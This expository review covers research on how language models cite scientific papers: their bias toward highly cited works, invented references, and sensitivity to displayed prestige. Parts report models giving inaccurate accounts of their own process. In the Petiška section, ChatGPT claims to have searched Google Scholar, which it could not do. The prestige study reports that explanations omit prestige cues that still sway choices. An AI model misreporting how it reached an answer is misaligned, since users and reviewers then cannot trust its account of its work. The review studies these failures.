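Human authors often cite famous papers, so a model that does the same may only be imitating them. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 goes further. They removed the citations from 166 machine-learning papers, had GPT-4 fill them in, and compared its references with the originals. The real works that GPT-4 cited had far more citations than those the human authors cited. Better recall of famous papers probably explains part of the gap, but later studies suggest that models also name famous papers more often.

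### Two early observations

Meta built the language model Galactica for scientific work. In one of several citation tests described in *Galactica* (2022), the model read the text up to a citation and had to supply the reference. Larger versions predicted citations more accurately, and their citations were distributed among papers more like those in real bibliographies. A model that matched the real distribution perfectly would cite famous papers as often as human authors do, so these results gave some reason to expect that any extra preference for famous papers would fade as models grew.

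Individual references can be wrong even when their overall spread is realistic. In *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024), the largest version of Galactica tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, had the right paper among its first ten suggestions in 4% of computer-science cases and 0.3% of cases in a group of papers with no citations. A simple keyword search did so in 19% and 38% of cases, respectively.

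*ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (Petiška, April 2023) reported that ChatGPT mostly cited famous work. Petiška had it name ten branches of environmental science and write the introduction to a review article on each, with 25 references. The references had a median of 1,184.5 citations, and the most common journal was Nature.

However, the citation counts also came from ChatGPT. Petiška told it to add the number of Google Scholar citations to each reference it had listed. Some of the published figures are impossible because the median is higher than the maximum. In environmental engineering the median is 5,590 citations and the maximum 1,024, and in environmental policy the median is 11,030 and the maximum 1,045. Petiška also did not report checking whether the references existed, and had no human bibliographies to compare them with.

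The full title goes further and claims that ChatGPT relied "solely on Google Scholar's citation counts". The evidence for this is ChatGPT's answers to Petiška's questions. When Petiška asked for counts from Web of Science and Scopus, ChatGPT replied that it had no access to either, but that its training data included counts from Google Scholar. When Petiška asked how it had chosen its references, it described searching a database such as Google Scholar for highly cited articles. It could not run such a search, and at other times it replied that it could not look up Google Scholar counts.

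A chatbot generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text, so it can make them up just as it can make up references. Even if the training data contained Google Scholar counts, that would not show that ChatGPT used them. It could have the same preference because famous papers appear often in its training text.

### Replacing the citations in an introduction

The 166 papers in Algaba and colleagues' experiment appeared at four AI conferences: 72 at NeurIPS, 38 at ICML, 31 at ICLR and 25 at AAAI. All went online between March 2022 and October 2023, after the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version tested, so the model could not have memorized their reference lists.

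Algaba and colleagues kept each paper's author names, conference name, abstract and introduction. They replaced every citation with a number in square brackets and asked GPT-4 to suggest one reference for each number. The introductions cited 3,066 works. Five runs gave 14,554 pairs of a human reference and GPT-4's suggestion for the same position.

This design avoids two problems with the earlier experiments. GPT-4 was not asked for important or influential papers, as Naser's models were, and the human authors' text determined the topics. Each suggestion can also be compared with the work that experts cited at that point.

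A program then looked up each suggestion in Semantic Scholar and compared its title and authors with the three closest matches. The researchers labelled a sample of 100 matches by hand and found that the program was right about 95. It had classed the other five, all real works, as non-existent, so the true share of real works is probably slightly higher than the published one. Like Naser's program, it ignored volumes and page numbers, so many of the references it classed as existing could have those details wrong.

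The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-4 in November 2023. In July 2024, they repeated it three times each with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows averages over the runs.

| Share of all suggestions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in Semantic Scholar | 64% | 73% | 88% |
| Cited anywhere in the original paper | 17% | 33% | 41% |
| Cited in the introduction | 13% | 25% | 33% |
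| Same work as the human reference at that position | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| Same work, counting only citations that stand alone | 13% | 18% | 28% |

The last row excludes grouped citations, because the order of works within a group is arbitrary. Even for single citations, GPT-4 named the work the authors had cited only about one time in eight. Its runs also differed greatly, with any two overlapping by 17% on average.

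Most of GPT-4's other real suggestions were still relevant. More than half of the real works did not appear in the original paper but cited, or were cited by, the human references or other suggestions for the same paper. Only a small share had no such connection, so GPT-4 was not just listing famous machine-learning papers at random.

The higher figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may partly reflect memory of these papers, since both models had training data recent enough to include them.

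### A gap of more than a thousand citations

The median citation count of GPT-4's real suggestions was 1,326 higher than that of the human references. This comparison covers all the human references, including those for which GPT-4 invented a reference. When Algaba and colleagues kept only the 9,376 pairs in which GPT-4's suggestion was real, the gap was still 1,257.

GPT-4's median is the same in both comparisons, so the human median must have risen by 69 citations when the researchers dropped the other positions. Matching the positions therefore reduced the gap by only about 5%.

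The gap might also have arisen because GPT-4 suggested older works. Papers from 2022 and 2023 could cite works published after GPT-4's training data ended, which had had little time to collect citations. To check this, the researchers grouped the references into six periods by year of publication. GPT-4's suggestions had higher citation counts in every period, and the difference was largest for works from before 1989 and from 2010 onwards.

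They also compared references with similar title lengths, with the same number of authors, and from the same venue. The suggestions had more citations in these comparisons too. The same was true when they replaced the ordinary citation count with Semantic Scholar's count of influential citations, which is meant to leave out passing mentions.

These controls rule out several simple explanations, but each accounts for only one property. None accounts for recall, and GPT-4 could remember famous papers better than others from the same year and conference.

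### The papers humans cited where GPT-4 invented one

An invented reference has no citation count, but the human reference at the same position does. Algaba and colleagues used this to look for a link between fame and accuracy. They sorted the human references by what GPT-4 had suggested in their place:

- Where GPT-4 named a real work that the authors also cited somewhere in the paper, the human references had by far the most citations.
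- The human references had fewer citations across all the positions where GPT-4 named a real work.
- Where GPT-4 invented a work, they had the fewest.

The groups were very similar in publication year, title length, number of authors and venue, so the age of the human references is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 invented more works in some places than in others.

This supports Niimi's finding that accuracy rises with citation count, with the advantage that human authors, and not the model, picked the papers.

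But GPT-4 seldom cited the same work as the authors, even when it cited a real one, so the result doesn't show a failure to recall the human reference. A more likely explanation is that authors tend to cite little-known papers on specialized points, where there may be no famous paper for GPT-4 to cite. In that case, accuracy depends less on the fame of any one paper than on how well known the literature on the point is as a whole, as in Linardon and colleagues' comparison of mental disorders.

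The result for the first group is also partly circular. The group includes the positions where GPT-4 named the same work as the authors, so its human references have many citations partly because GPT-4's suggestions do.

### How much of the gap recall could explain

Comparing matched positions does not separate recall from choice, because discarding the positions where GPT-4 failed from both sides does not undo the selection on GPT-4's side. If GPT-4 chose evenly but recalled unevenly, as in the first section's example, the surviving suggestions would mostly be famous papers. The human references at the same positions would be fairly ordinary, unless GPT-4 tended to name famous papers exactly where the authors did. The rise of only 69 citations suggests that any such tendency was weak.

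The matched comparison would therefore show a gap even if GPT-4 had no stronger preference for famous papers than humans do. Assuming that the papers GPT-4 tried to name were as famous, on the whole, as the human references, this gap would be largest if fame alone decided which ones it got right. GPT-4 would then have invented references in place of the least-cited 36% and correctly named the other 64%. Half of the correctly named papers, or 32% of the original list, would lie above their median, which would put that median at the 68th percentile of the human references.

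Recall alone could raise the median by this much at most. In practice the effect would be smaller, because models also fail on some famous papers and succeed on some obscure ones. The limit falls as the share of real suggestions rises.

| Model | Real suggestions | Highest percentile of human references that recall alone could reach |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 68th |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 63rd |
| Claude 3.5 | 88% | 56th |

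Whether recall could explain GPT-4's gap depends on the difference in citation counts between the 50th and 68th percentiles of the human references, which the study does not report. Recall looks like a much weaker explanation for Claude 3.5. Algaba and colleagues found a similar citation bias in that model, but they show it in a plot without stating the size of the gap. If the gap was anywhere near as large as GPT-4's, citation counts would have to rise by more than a thousand between the 50th and 56th percentiles for recall to explain all of it.

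In a second part of the experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 which of its suggestions did not exist and asked it to replace them with real works. About 63% of the 5,178 replacements were real, which raised the total share of real suggestions to 87%. The real replacements had nearly the same spread of citation counts as the original real suggestions. So on its second try, too, GPT-4 often named famous papers where human authors had cited the least-known ones.

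The instruction to name existing works may have encouraged this, because a famous paper is a safe answer. A model may also choose a famous paper because it has retained little about the obscure ones on the topic, so recall and choice are hard to separate completely. Algaba and colleagues suggest that the bias could arise because famous papers appear often in the training data, but they leave the causal mechanism open.

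### Ten thousand papers from 19 fields

All the papers in the first experiment were about machine learning. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 10,000 papers in 19 fields, from medicine to philosophy. The sample came from 17.5 million papers in SciSciNet, a database for research on science. The papers appeared between 1999 and 2021 in journals that rank in the top quarter of their field.

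The task was also different. The researchers gave GPT-4o only the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of each paper and asked it for as many relevant references as the paper itself contained. The human lists contained 274,951 references in total. GPT-4o's contained 274,497, of which 116,939 (43%) matched a work in the database. The matching rules were strict, so this figure is probably too low.

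The share of real references was higher in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, partly because natural scientists cite more recent works, and GPT-4o was much less accurate with those. The share was only weakly correlated with the number of references requested (−0.10), although Niimi had found in trial runs with GPT-4.1 that longer lists consisted mostly of made-up references.

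GPT-4o's real references had a higher median citation count than the human references in all 19 fields and in every publication year. About 90% of GPT-4o's real references were among the most-cited 10% of works in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among human references.

The high figure for the top 1% could result from GPT-4o recalling highly cited works more accurately, even if it chose them no more often than humans do. Suppose that 28% of human references are in the top 1%. If 28% of GPT-4o's references were also to such works and it got every one of them right, they would make up 28 of every 43 real references, or about 65%.

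Algaba and colleagues also made a comparison that deals with this problem. For each paper, they counted GPT-4o's real references and selected the same number of human references, starting with the most cited. If a paper had 30 references and GPT-4o named 13 real works, they compared those 13 with the 13 most-cited works on the human list. GPT-4o's references still had a higher median citation count.

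This is the best evidence for a choice effect in either study. If GPT-4o had chosen papers that were cited as often as the human references, and had recalled only the most cited of them correctly, those correct references would have been cited about as often as the top of the human list. They were cited more often, so GPT-4o must have chosen more highly cited papers to begin with. The test is strict because it allows for recall that depends perfectly on citation count, and real recall depends on it much less closely.

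These results don't show that GPT-4o would choose differently from a human with the same information. The human authors knew their whole paper and cited works for particular methods, data and results, while GPT-4o saw only an abstract, which contains few such details. A researcher suggesting 30 references from an abstract alone might also name mostly general and well-known works. GPT-4o's real references also included a larger share of books, which tend to be cited more than articles. But books don't explain the whole gap, because the journal articles that GPT-4o named had about as many citations as the books on the human lists.

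### Six newer models and a narrower task

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, gave the models more context. They took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences held in 2025 and removed one citing sentence at a time. Each of six models received the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. It had to write a new sentence with the same number of citations. The human-written sentences contained 132,913 citations.

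On average, the models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human references of the same type. Liu and colleagues used the geometric mean, which keeps a few extremely famous papers from dominating the result. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest ratio, 4.45. The ratio was 3.59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 3.58 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

DeepSeek also had the highest share of references that matched a database record, 81.9%. This is close to the 86.7% that the program matched among human references, which is the most one could expect from a model that invented nothing. DeepSeek had the largest bias toward famous papers despite having the fewest failures. This is further evidence for a choice effect, since the model with the fewest failures should show the smallest bias if famous papers stood out only because models fail on the others.

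The bias also doesn't seem to disappear as models grow, although the results for Galactica might have suggested it would. Galactica was trained specifically on scientific text with marked citations, so its results may not carry over to general chatbots.

The size of the bias also depends on why an author cites a work. Liu and colleagues had another language model sort the citations into three types. Works that human authors cited critically, to disagree with them or improve on them, had 322 citations on average, compared with 583 for works cited in support and 670 for works only mentioned. All six models wrote a smaller share of critical citations than the human authors, 11% to 17% compared with 19%. This alone would shift their references towards more highly cited papers, but it can't explain the ratios above, which compare citations of the same type.

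### The choice of comparison group

Tian, Liu and Bu (2024), in *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*, concluded the opposite, that models have no extra preference for highly cited papers. They asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI, such as deep learning. The recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those in the comparison group.

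That group consisted of 50 classic papers per area, which Tian and colleagues found by sorting papers by citation count and then screening them by hand. Because the group was selected for high citation counts, a list could hardly have more citations than it did. The result shows that the models did not name only the greatest classics, but they may still strongly favor famous papers over those that human authors usually cite.

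Tian and colleagues also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, even if it existed. This rule raises the average citation count of the remaining papers, so the real papers that the models recommended probably had even fewer citations on average than the published comparison suggests. It also means that the reported error rates of 40% to 50% can't serve as estimates of how often the models invented papers.

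### Which human tendencies the models exaggerate

Research has found that human authors prefer to cite works that are already highly cited, recent, short-titled, published in well-known venues or written by several authors. They also cite themselves. GPT-4 and GPT-4o exaggerated only some of these tendencies.

| Property of the real references, compared with human ones | GPT-4, 166 papers | GPT-4o, 10,000 papers |
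|---|---|---|
| Citation count | Higher | Higher |
| Title | Shorter | Shorter |
| Number of authors | Fewer | Fewer |
| Publication year | Older | Same median |
| References to the citing authors' own work | Not reported | Fewer |

GPT-4's preference for highly cited works is the clearest case of it exaggerating a human tendency. Its shorter titles also fit a human tendency, but they may have more to do with recall. In the first experiment, GPT-4's invented references had titles about as long as the human ones, while its real references had the shortest titles. A short title leaves fewer chances for a mistake, so GPT-4 may have produced references with titles of ordinary length and gotten the short ones right more often.

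It is harder to judge whether GPT-4o shares the human preference for recent work. Algaba and colleagues conclude that it favours recent references, but this is true only when the references it invented are included. Its real references had the same median year as the human ones, with fewer works from before 2000, more from 2000 to 2012, and fewer from the most recent years. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models cited older papers than the human authors did.

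Two human citation tendencies were weaker in the models. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4o named works with fewer authors, although human researchers tend to cite the work of larger teams. GPT-4o also cited the authors' own earlier papers less often, even though it had been told who the authors were. Liu and colleagues similarly found that human authors often cited people close to them in a co-author network, particularly in support of a claim, while the models cited more distant researchers. Models may therefore reduce favouritism towards colleagues but increase the attention paid to famous papers.

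In the first experiment, GPT-4's references came from much the same conferences and journals as the human ones. Where they differed, GPT-4 tended to choose preprints, NeurIPS papers and papers from less common venues.

The works GPT-4o suggested also cite one another much as the works on a human reference list do. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, drew a network for each of the same 10,000 papers, with the works as points and the citations between them as lines. They trained a program to tell GPT-4o's networks from human ones by features such as the number of lines and how tightly the points cluster. The program was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognized networks of random works from the same field with an accuracy of about 90% or more.

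These features describe only the links within each list. A list can have an ordinary network and still consist of works that thousands of other papers cite, so the similarity does not contradict the citation bias.

The titles made it much easier to tell GPT-4o's lists from human ones. When the researchers turned the titles into lists of numbers, as Niimi had done with whole references, the same kind of program was right 83% of the time, and more advanced programs that also used the network reached about 93%. For references from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, the simpler program was right about 77% of the time. A program trained on GPT-4o's lists also recognized Claude's about 72% of the time, so the two models' references must differ from human ones in some of the same ways. Mobini and colleagues did not determine what those differences are, but they could include a preference for general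 topics or well-known works, or just the shorter titles.

GPT-4o named no existing works for 779 of the 10,000 papers, compared with 89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

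## Choosing among real papers with their fame hidden

A model that picks papers from a supplied list doesn't have to recall their references, so poor recall can't explain which ones it leaves out. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models lists of real papers without their citation counts, venues or real authors. The models still gave a large share of their citations to a few papers, and models from different companies favoured much the same ones. But the study doesn't show that these were the most famous papers on the lists.

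### Ten citations from a list of thirty

Alemohammad and colleagues built a pool of 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a method for training a small model to imitate a larger one. The papers dated from 2015 to 2022 and had between 50 and 500 citations. For each request, a program drew 30 of them at random. The model received the real titles and abstracts with invented author surnames and randomly reassigned years. It had to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten of the papers. Each model received 120 requests, so each paper appeared about 30 times per model.

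The limit of ten was essential. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones.

For comparison, a program picked the same number of papers at random from each list, and the researchers repeated this 150 times. Random choice gives each paper about ten citations on average, but some get more by chance. The twelve most-cited papers, a tenth of the pool, received 15.6% of the citations, compared with the 10% they would get from an even split.

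When the models chose, the most-cited tenth of papers received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the citations. The higher share is about 30 citations per paper, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have cited these papers nearly every time they appeared.

Every model also left at least 2 of the 120 papers uncited across all 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 20. Under random choice, a paper has a 1 in 4 chance of appearing in any one list and a 1 in 3 chance of being cited if it appears, or 1 in 12 overall. The probability that it is never cited in 120 requests is therefore (11/12)^120, about 3 in 100,000.

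### Why mixing models doesn't help much

For each model, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often it cited each paper than random choice would. These preferences correlated between models at 0.65 on average, or 0.71 after a correction for noise. With the correction, models from the same company correlated at 0.77 to 0.83 and models from different companies at 0.63 to 0.70. All eleven models cited the same paper from a given list in 2.5% of cases. If they had chosen independently, this would have happened about once in 200,000.

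Using several models evens out the citations only partly. The researchers tested this by counting how many references two bibliographies share. Two random selections of ten from a pool of 120 share 10 × 10 / 120 = 0.83 references on average. Two bibliographies from the same model shared about 0.50 more than that. When the researchers mixed all eleven models equally, the excess fell to 0.36, which is 72% of the single-model excess.

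Mixing cancels out only the preferences that the models do not share. If 70% of the excess comes from a shared preference and 30% from each model's own preferences, a mix of eleven models keeps all of the shared part and an eleventh of the rest. That leaves 0.70 + 0.30/11 = 73% of the excess, close to the measured 72%.

An unequal mix of models can do better. The best mix left 55% of the excess when the researchers chose the proportions using half of the requests and tested them on the other half. When they used all the requests, the best mix contained only the three models that concentrated their citations least. The best single model left 60%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the most selective models, and combining the rest added little.

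### What the favoured papers have in common

The models' preferences depended mostly on what the papers were about. To test whether wording mattered, Alemohammad and colleagues had all eleven models rewrite the titles and abstracts, and ran GPT-5 mini on each new version. Four versions changed the wording thoroughly while keeping the meaning. GPT-5 mini's preferences on these versions correlated at 0.96 or more with its original ones.

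In another test, the researchers gave each title and abstract a different surname, year and place in the lists. GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the text. Overall, content accounted for about 90% of the variation in its preferences. The invented surnames and years accounted for about 5%, mostly because of the surnames, even though these were random.

The models tended to favour papers that used words about the method itself, such as "teacher", "student" and "distill", over those that used words for applications, such as "video" and "speech". An index based on such words correlated at 0.54 with the models' shared preference. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the most favoured papers, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among the least.

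Relevance could explain this preference. Every request asked for a text on knowledge distillation or model compression, but the pool included "A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft" and "Learning Perception-Aware Agile Flight in Cluttered Environments". A model that chooses papers about distillation methods over these two is doing what most readers would want. Alemohammad and colleagues reject this explanation because human experts who saw the same lists did not show the same preference.

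### The human comparison

Eight researchers who knew the field chose papers for 53 of the 120 requests. They saw the same lists as the models and had the same limit of ten papers, but they didn't have to write a text. The models therefore also completed these 53 requests without being asked for any prose.

| 53 requests | Share of citations to the top tenth | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18% to 19% | 1 to 2 |
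| Experts, selecting only | 18.9% | 2 |
| Models, writing a text | 24.5% to 31.9% | 8 to 26 |
| Models, selecting only | 22.9% to 34.5% | 6 to 53 |

The experts' choices look random by both measures, but the models' choices do not. Most models became more selective when they didn't have to write, so the difference between selecting and writing doesn't explain why the models differ from the experts.

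But one person handled 41 of the 53 requests, so the table mainly compares eleven models with that person. The other seven experts covered only 12 requests, too few to show whether they had a preference. Pooling people with different tastes can also make their combined choices look more even than any one person's.

Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that the experts' preferences could be at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. They describe this as a sensitivity bound, not a formal confidence limit. It applies to the pooled choices, so it doesn't measure how strong any one expert's preferences were.

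It is also strange that the experts had no detectable preference, since someone writing about knowledge distillation would presumably choose a paper on distillation methods over one on drone flight. The experts may have chosen papers to suit a different argument each time, or worked quickly and paid little attention to the abstracts. The study makes it unlikely that its main expert shared the models' strong preference, but it is weak evidence that relevance plays no part in that preference.

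### Concentration without evidence of fame

Alemohammad and colleagues list the titles and research areas of all 120 papers, but not their citation counts, and they do not report whether the favoured papers had more citations than the neglected ones. The study therefore shows that choices were concentrated on some of the papers, but it does not show a preference for famous ones.

The pool is also a poor test of such a preference because it leaves out the most famous papers. Most of the models in Naser's audit cited papers with a median citation count above 500, the maximum in this pool.

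The researchers suggest two possible explanations for the shared preference. The models may have learned citation habits from their training text, and so favour papers, or kinds of papers, that people often cite. Or they may have developed similar criteria for what makes a paper citable, regardless of how often it has been cited. Rewriting the abstracts can't separate these explanations, because a model could still recognize a well-known paper from its ideas.

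Looking up the 120 citation counts would be an easy first step. If the favoured papers had no more citations than the others, a learned preference for particular famous papers would be unlikely. A strong correlation between citations and the models' choices would be harder to interpret, since the qualities that lead people to cite a paper might also lead models to choose it. Papers published after the models' training data ends would make a better test, because the models can't have learned how often people cite them.

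### When models cite their own papers

Alemohammad and colleagues also repeated the task over twelve rounds with eight models from OpenAI and Google. They left out Anthropic's models, which often exceeded the limit of ten citations in later rounds. After each round, they added the model's 120 texts to the pool as new papers. By the last round, the pool held 1,440 papers, of which 120 were real.

The models became increasingly likely to cite the real papers they were shown. On average, the citation rate rose from 33% of appearances to 63%, while random choice would have kept it at about 32%. But by the last round, an average list of 30 contained only 2.4 real papers, and real papers' share of all citations had fallen from 100% to 15.6%.

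Competition for the ten places explains part of the rising rate. If a model prefers real papers, each one is more likely to be cited when fewer others are on the list. The number of real papers on a list varied by chance within each round, so the researchers could test this. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional real paper made the others about 3 percentage points less likely to be cited. The effect was in the same direction in all eight models, although in two of them it was small enough that it could be due to chance.

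The model-written papers may also have become less attractive over time. In the second round, when half the pool was real, the models cited real and model-written papers about equally often. In the last round, they cited the oldest model-written papers about 40% of the times those papers appeared, and most later ones about 28% of the time. So the rising rate for real papers doesn't prove that the models strongly preferred them from the start.

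The models agreed much less about the new papers than about the real ones, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.68. Each model was probably judging its own new papers, because the pool grew by 120 papers a round, which is the output of one model. Low agreement about different papers would not be surprising, so the gap may not be evidence of absorbed citation habits, even though the models could not have learned anything about the new papers in training.

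### Displaying authors, venues and citation counts

The surnames had a small effect on GPT-5 mini. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested author names that carry information, in this case gender. Four models received the titles and abstracts of 660 articles from 22 research fields and, for each article, selected the ten most relevant papers from 20 to 48 of its own references. He replaced the author names with invented ones that were clearly male or female, and rotated them so that each paper appeared with both.

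GPT-4o selected papers with male names more often when one gender outnumbered the other on the list. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had no consistent preference for either gender. But in lists of 30 or more papers with mostly male names, GPT-4o and both Claude models favoured papers with male names. No model showed a significant difference when the list had equal numbers of male and female names. Displayed names can affect which papers a model selects, although the names here indicated gender rather than fame.

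In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested signs of fame more directly. They asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer-science papers for each of 250 research questions. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' names, affiliations and h-indices. An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.

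The researchers then swapped these details between high-ranking and low-ranking papers while leaving the titles and abstracts alone. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases. The rate was 22% to 27% for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 63% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Models often give different answers to the same request, and Jinadu and colleagues do not report how often the recommendation changed when the input stayed the same. In Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, two GPT-5 mini bibliographies for an identical request shared only about seven of ten papers. Picking a single best paper may be more stable than picking ten, but the 39.2% probably overestimates the effect of prestige.

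The kinds of papers that the models recommended are better evidence, because random variation alone would not shift them in one direction.

| Paper's real standing | Share of candidates | Recommendations with real details | Recommendations after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent (2024 to 2026) | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

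High-ranking papers lost much of their advantage when they were shown with the details of low-ranking ones, so the displayed details clearly affect the choice. They were still chosen slightly more often than their share of the candidates would predict, which suggests that their content helped too.

The swap changed everything at once, so it can't show how much the citation count contributed. Jinadu and colleagues give a rough idea in a pilot study with three small models. They paired the same title and abstract with the details of different papers and estimated the effect of each detail. Venue had the largest effect. By their coefficients, an increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of a recommendation by about 24% for venue and 10% for citation count. Together, the details explained little of the variation in the models' picks.

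In a third condition, the researchers gave middle-ranking papers famous authors, leading venues and three to five times as many citations. The models recommended these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. For the three newest models, the rate was slightly below chance. This effect is much weaker than that of the swap, which suggests that impressive details do little for a paper if other papers on the list look just as impressive.

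When recommendations changed in this condition, 68% moved to a paper with a higher overall prestige score, and 51% moved to a paper with more citations, as one would expect by chance. The second figure doesn't show that the models ignored citation counts. In one example, the researchers raised a paper's count from 22 to 110, while another paper on the list had 767. A model that switched from the second paper to the first would have chosen the paper with the inflated count, even though it still had fewer citations.

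Telling the models to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract reduced how often a swap changed their choice, from 44% to 31%. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much further, from 32% to 8%. An explanation that doesn't mention citation counts is therefore poor evidence that they had no influence.

### What search can and can't fix

Models rarely invent references when they have to choose from real papers. In Alemohammad and colleagues' first round, at most 1.2% of each model's citations, on average, didn't match any of the supplied papers, and some of those may have been real papers from outside the list.

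A search tool can help in the same way, but only if the model takes its references from the results. Web search made little difference for most of the models Xu and colleagues tested, and the models Rao and Callison-Burch tested still made more errors with little-cited papers.

Citation bias is a separate problem, because a search engine can also favor famous papers. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (Ji, Lei and colleagues, 2025) simulated a research community in which language models wrote papers, searched for earlier work and cited some of what they found. In the standard version, the search engine found papers similar to the query and returned the 20 with the most citations. A second version returned 20 relevant papers at random, and a third kept the standard ranking but hid all citation counts.

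Having the search engine return random papers reduced the dominance of the most-cited papers more than hiding citation counts did. Hiding the counts had an effect with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini but no substantial effect with GPT-3.5. Ji and colleagues conclude that the search engine contributed more to this dominance than the models' own preference for highly cited papers did.

This result comes partly from the design, because the researchers set the standard search engine to put the most-cited papers first. The models are also old, and they ran each simulation only three times. But the same effect is plausible in real systems. A model can cite only the papers its search returns, so if the search engine ranks by citations, even a model with no bias toward famous papers will mostly cite them.

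Search can therefore reduce invented references if the model uses what it finds, but there is no comparable evidence that search reduces citation bias. Jinadu and colleagues supplied the papers themselves, and Ji and colleagues used a simulation, so neither experiment measures the bias of a working research assistant. Measuring it would require giving the same assistant the same questions with and without search and comparing the citation counts of the papers it cites. Repeating the comparison with a search engine that ignores citation counts would show how much of any remaining bias comes from the model.

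## What has been found in published papers

In the experiments so far, researchers asked models for references and checked the results. In real papers, authors choose which of a model's suggestions to cite. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: arXiv (preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (preprints in biology), SSRN (preprints in the social sciences, law and the humanities) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). They estimate that papers added to these collections in 2025 contain 146,932 invented references.

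### Separating inventions from ordinary errors

As in Naser's audit, an unmatched reference may be real. It may describe a website, or a program may have misread its title. Zhao and colleagues first searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for every title and found 95.1% of them. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove entries that were not academic works and to clean up misread titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

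The researchers estimated how many of the references that still had no match were invented, without trying to identify which ones. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they treated that level as the rate of ordinary errors and counted only the excess as invented. If 1% of references had always failed to match and 1.4% failed now, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented.

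| Collection | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Number invented that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central accounts for 64% of the monthly total, but the researchers checked only a 10% sample of its papers. The figure for all of 2025 also assumes that the trend up to August continued until December. The high rate for SSRN needs some caution, because 767 invented references at a rate of 1.91% would mean only about 40,000 references that month, out of nearly 27 million in the full SSRN data.

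Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also count as invention, such as works cited in 2025 having had less time to enter the databases than works cited in 2021. But invented references were more common in papers whose abstracts showed signs of model-written text, and the two rates correlated at 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. A delay in indexing would not obviously produce that pattern.

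The method also misses some invented references. The Google Scholar check accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so an invented reference that several authors copied could pass as real. References with the right title but other details garbled also passed.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that authors take a mixture of real and invented references from models and don't check all of them.

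Invented references are also becoming more common in biomedical journals. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) report that one in 2,828 papers contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in about 2.5 million papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

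The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so they could detect an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. Their figures are therefore better evidence of the trend in invented references than of how common they are.

A third estimate, also higher, comes from *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, Nature). A program screened about 4,000 publications from 2025, and reporters examined the 100 it rated most suspicious. They found invalid references in 65, or about 1.6% of the whole sample.

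### Whom the invented references credit

Invented references can name real people. Naddaf and Quill examine one that credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 review of single-session treatments in mental health. Schleider works on such treatments, and Abel and Weisz have written papers with her, but the review doesn't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a similar case in computing education, where the named authors were all prominent but had written nothing together that year.

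Real references often name prominent people too, so such examples can't show that invented references favour them. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the authors named in invented references on arXiv with those named in real references from the same month and field. They could not be sure that any single reference was invented, so they gave each unmatched one a probability of being invented. In the example above, where 1.4% of references fail to match and 1% would have failed anyway, that probability is 0.4/1.4, or 29%. They then estimated how the named authors' records change as this probability rises.

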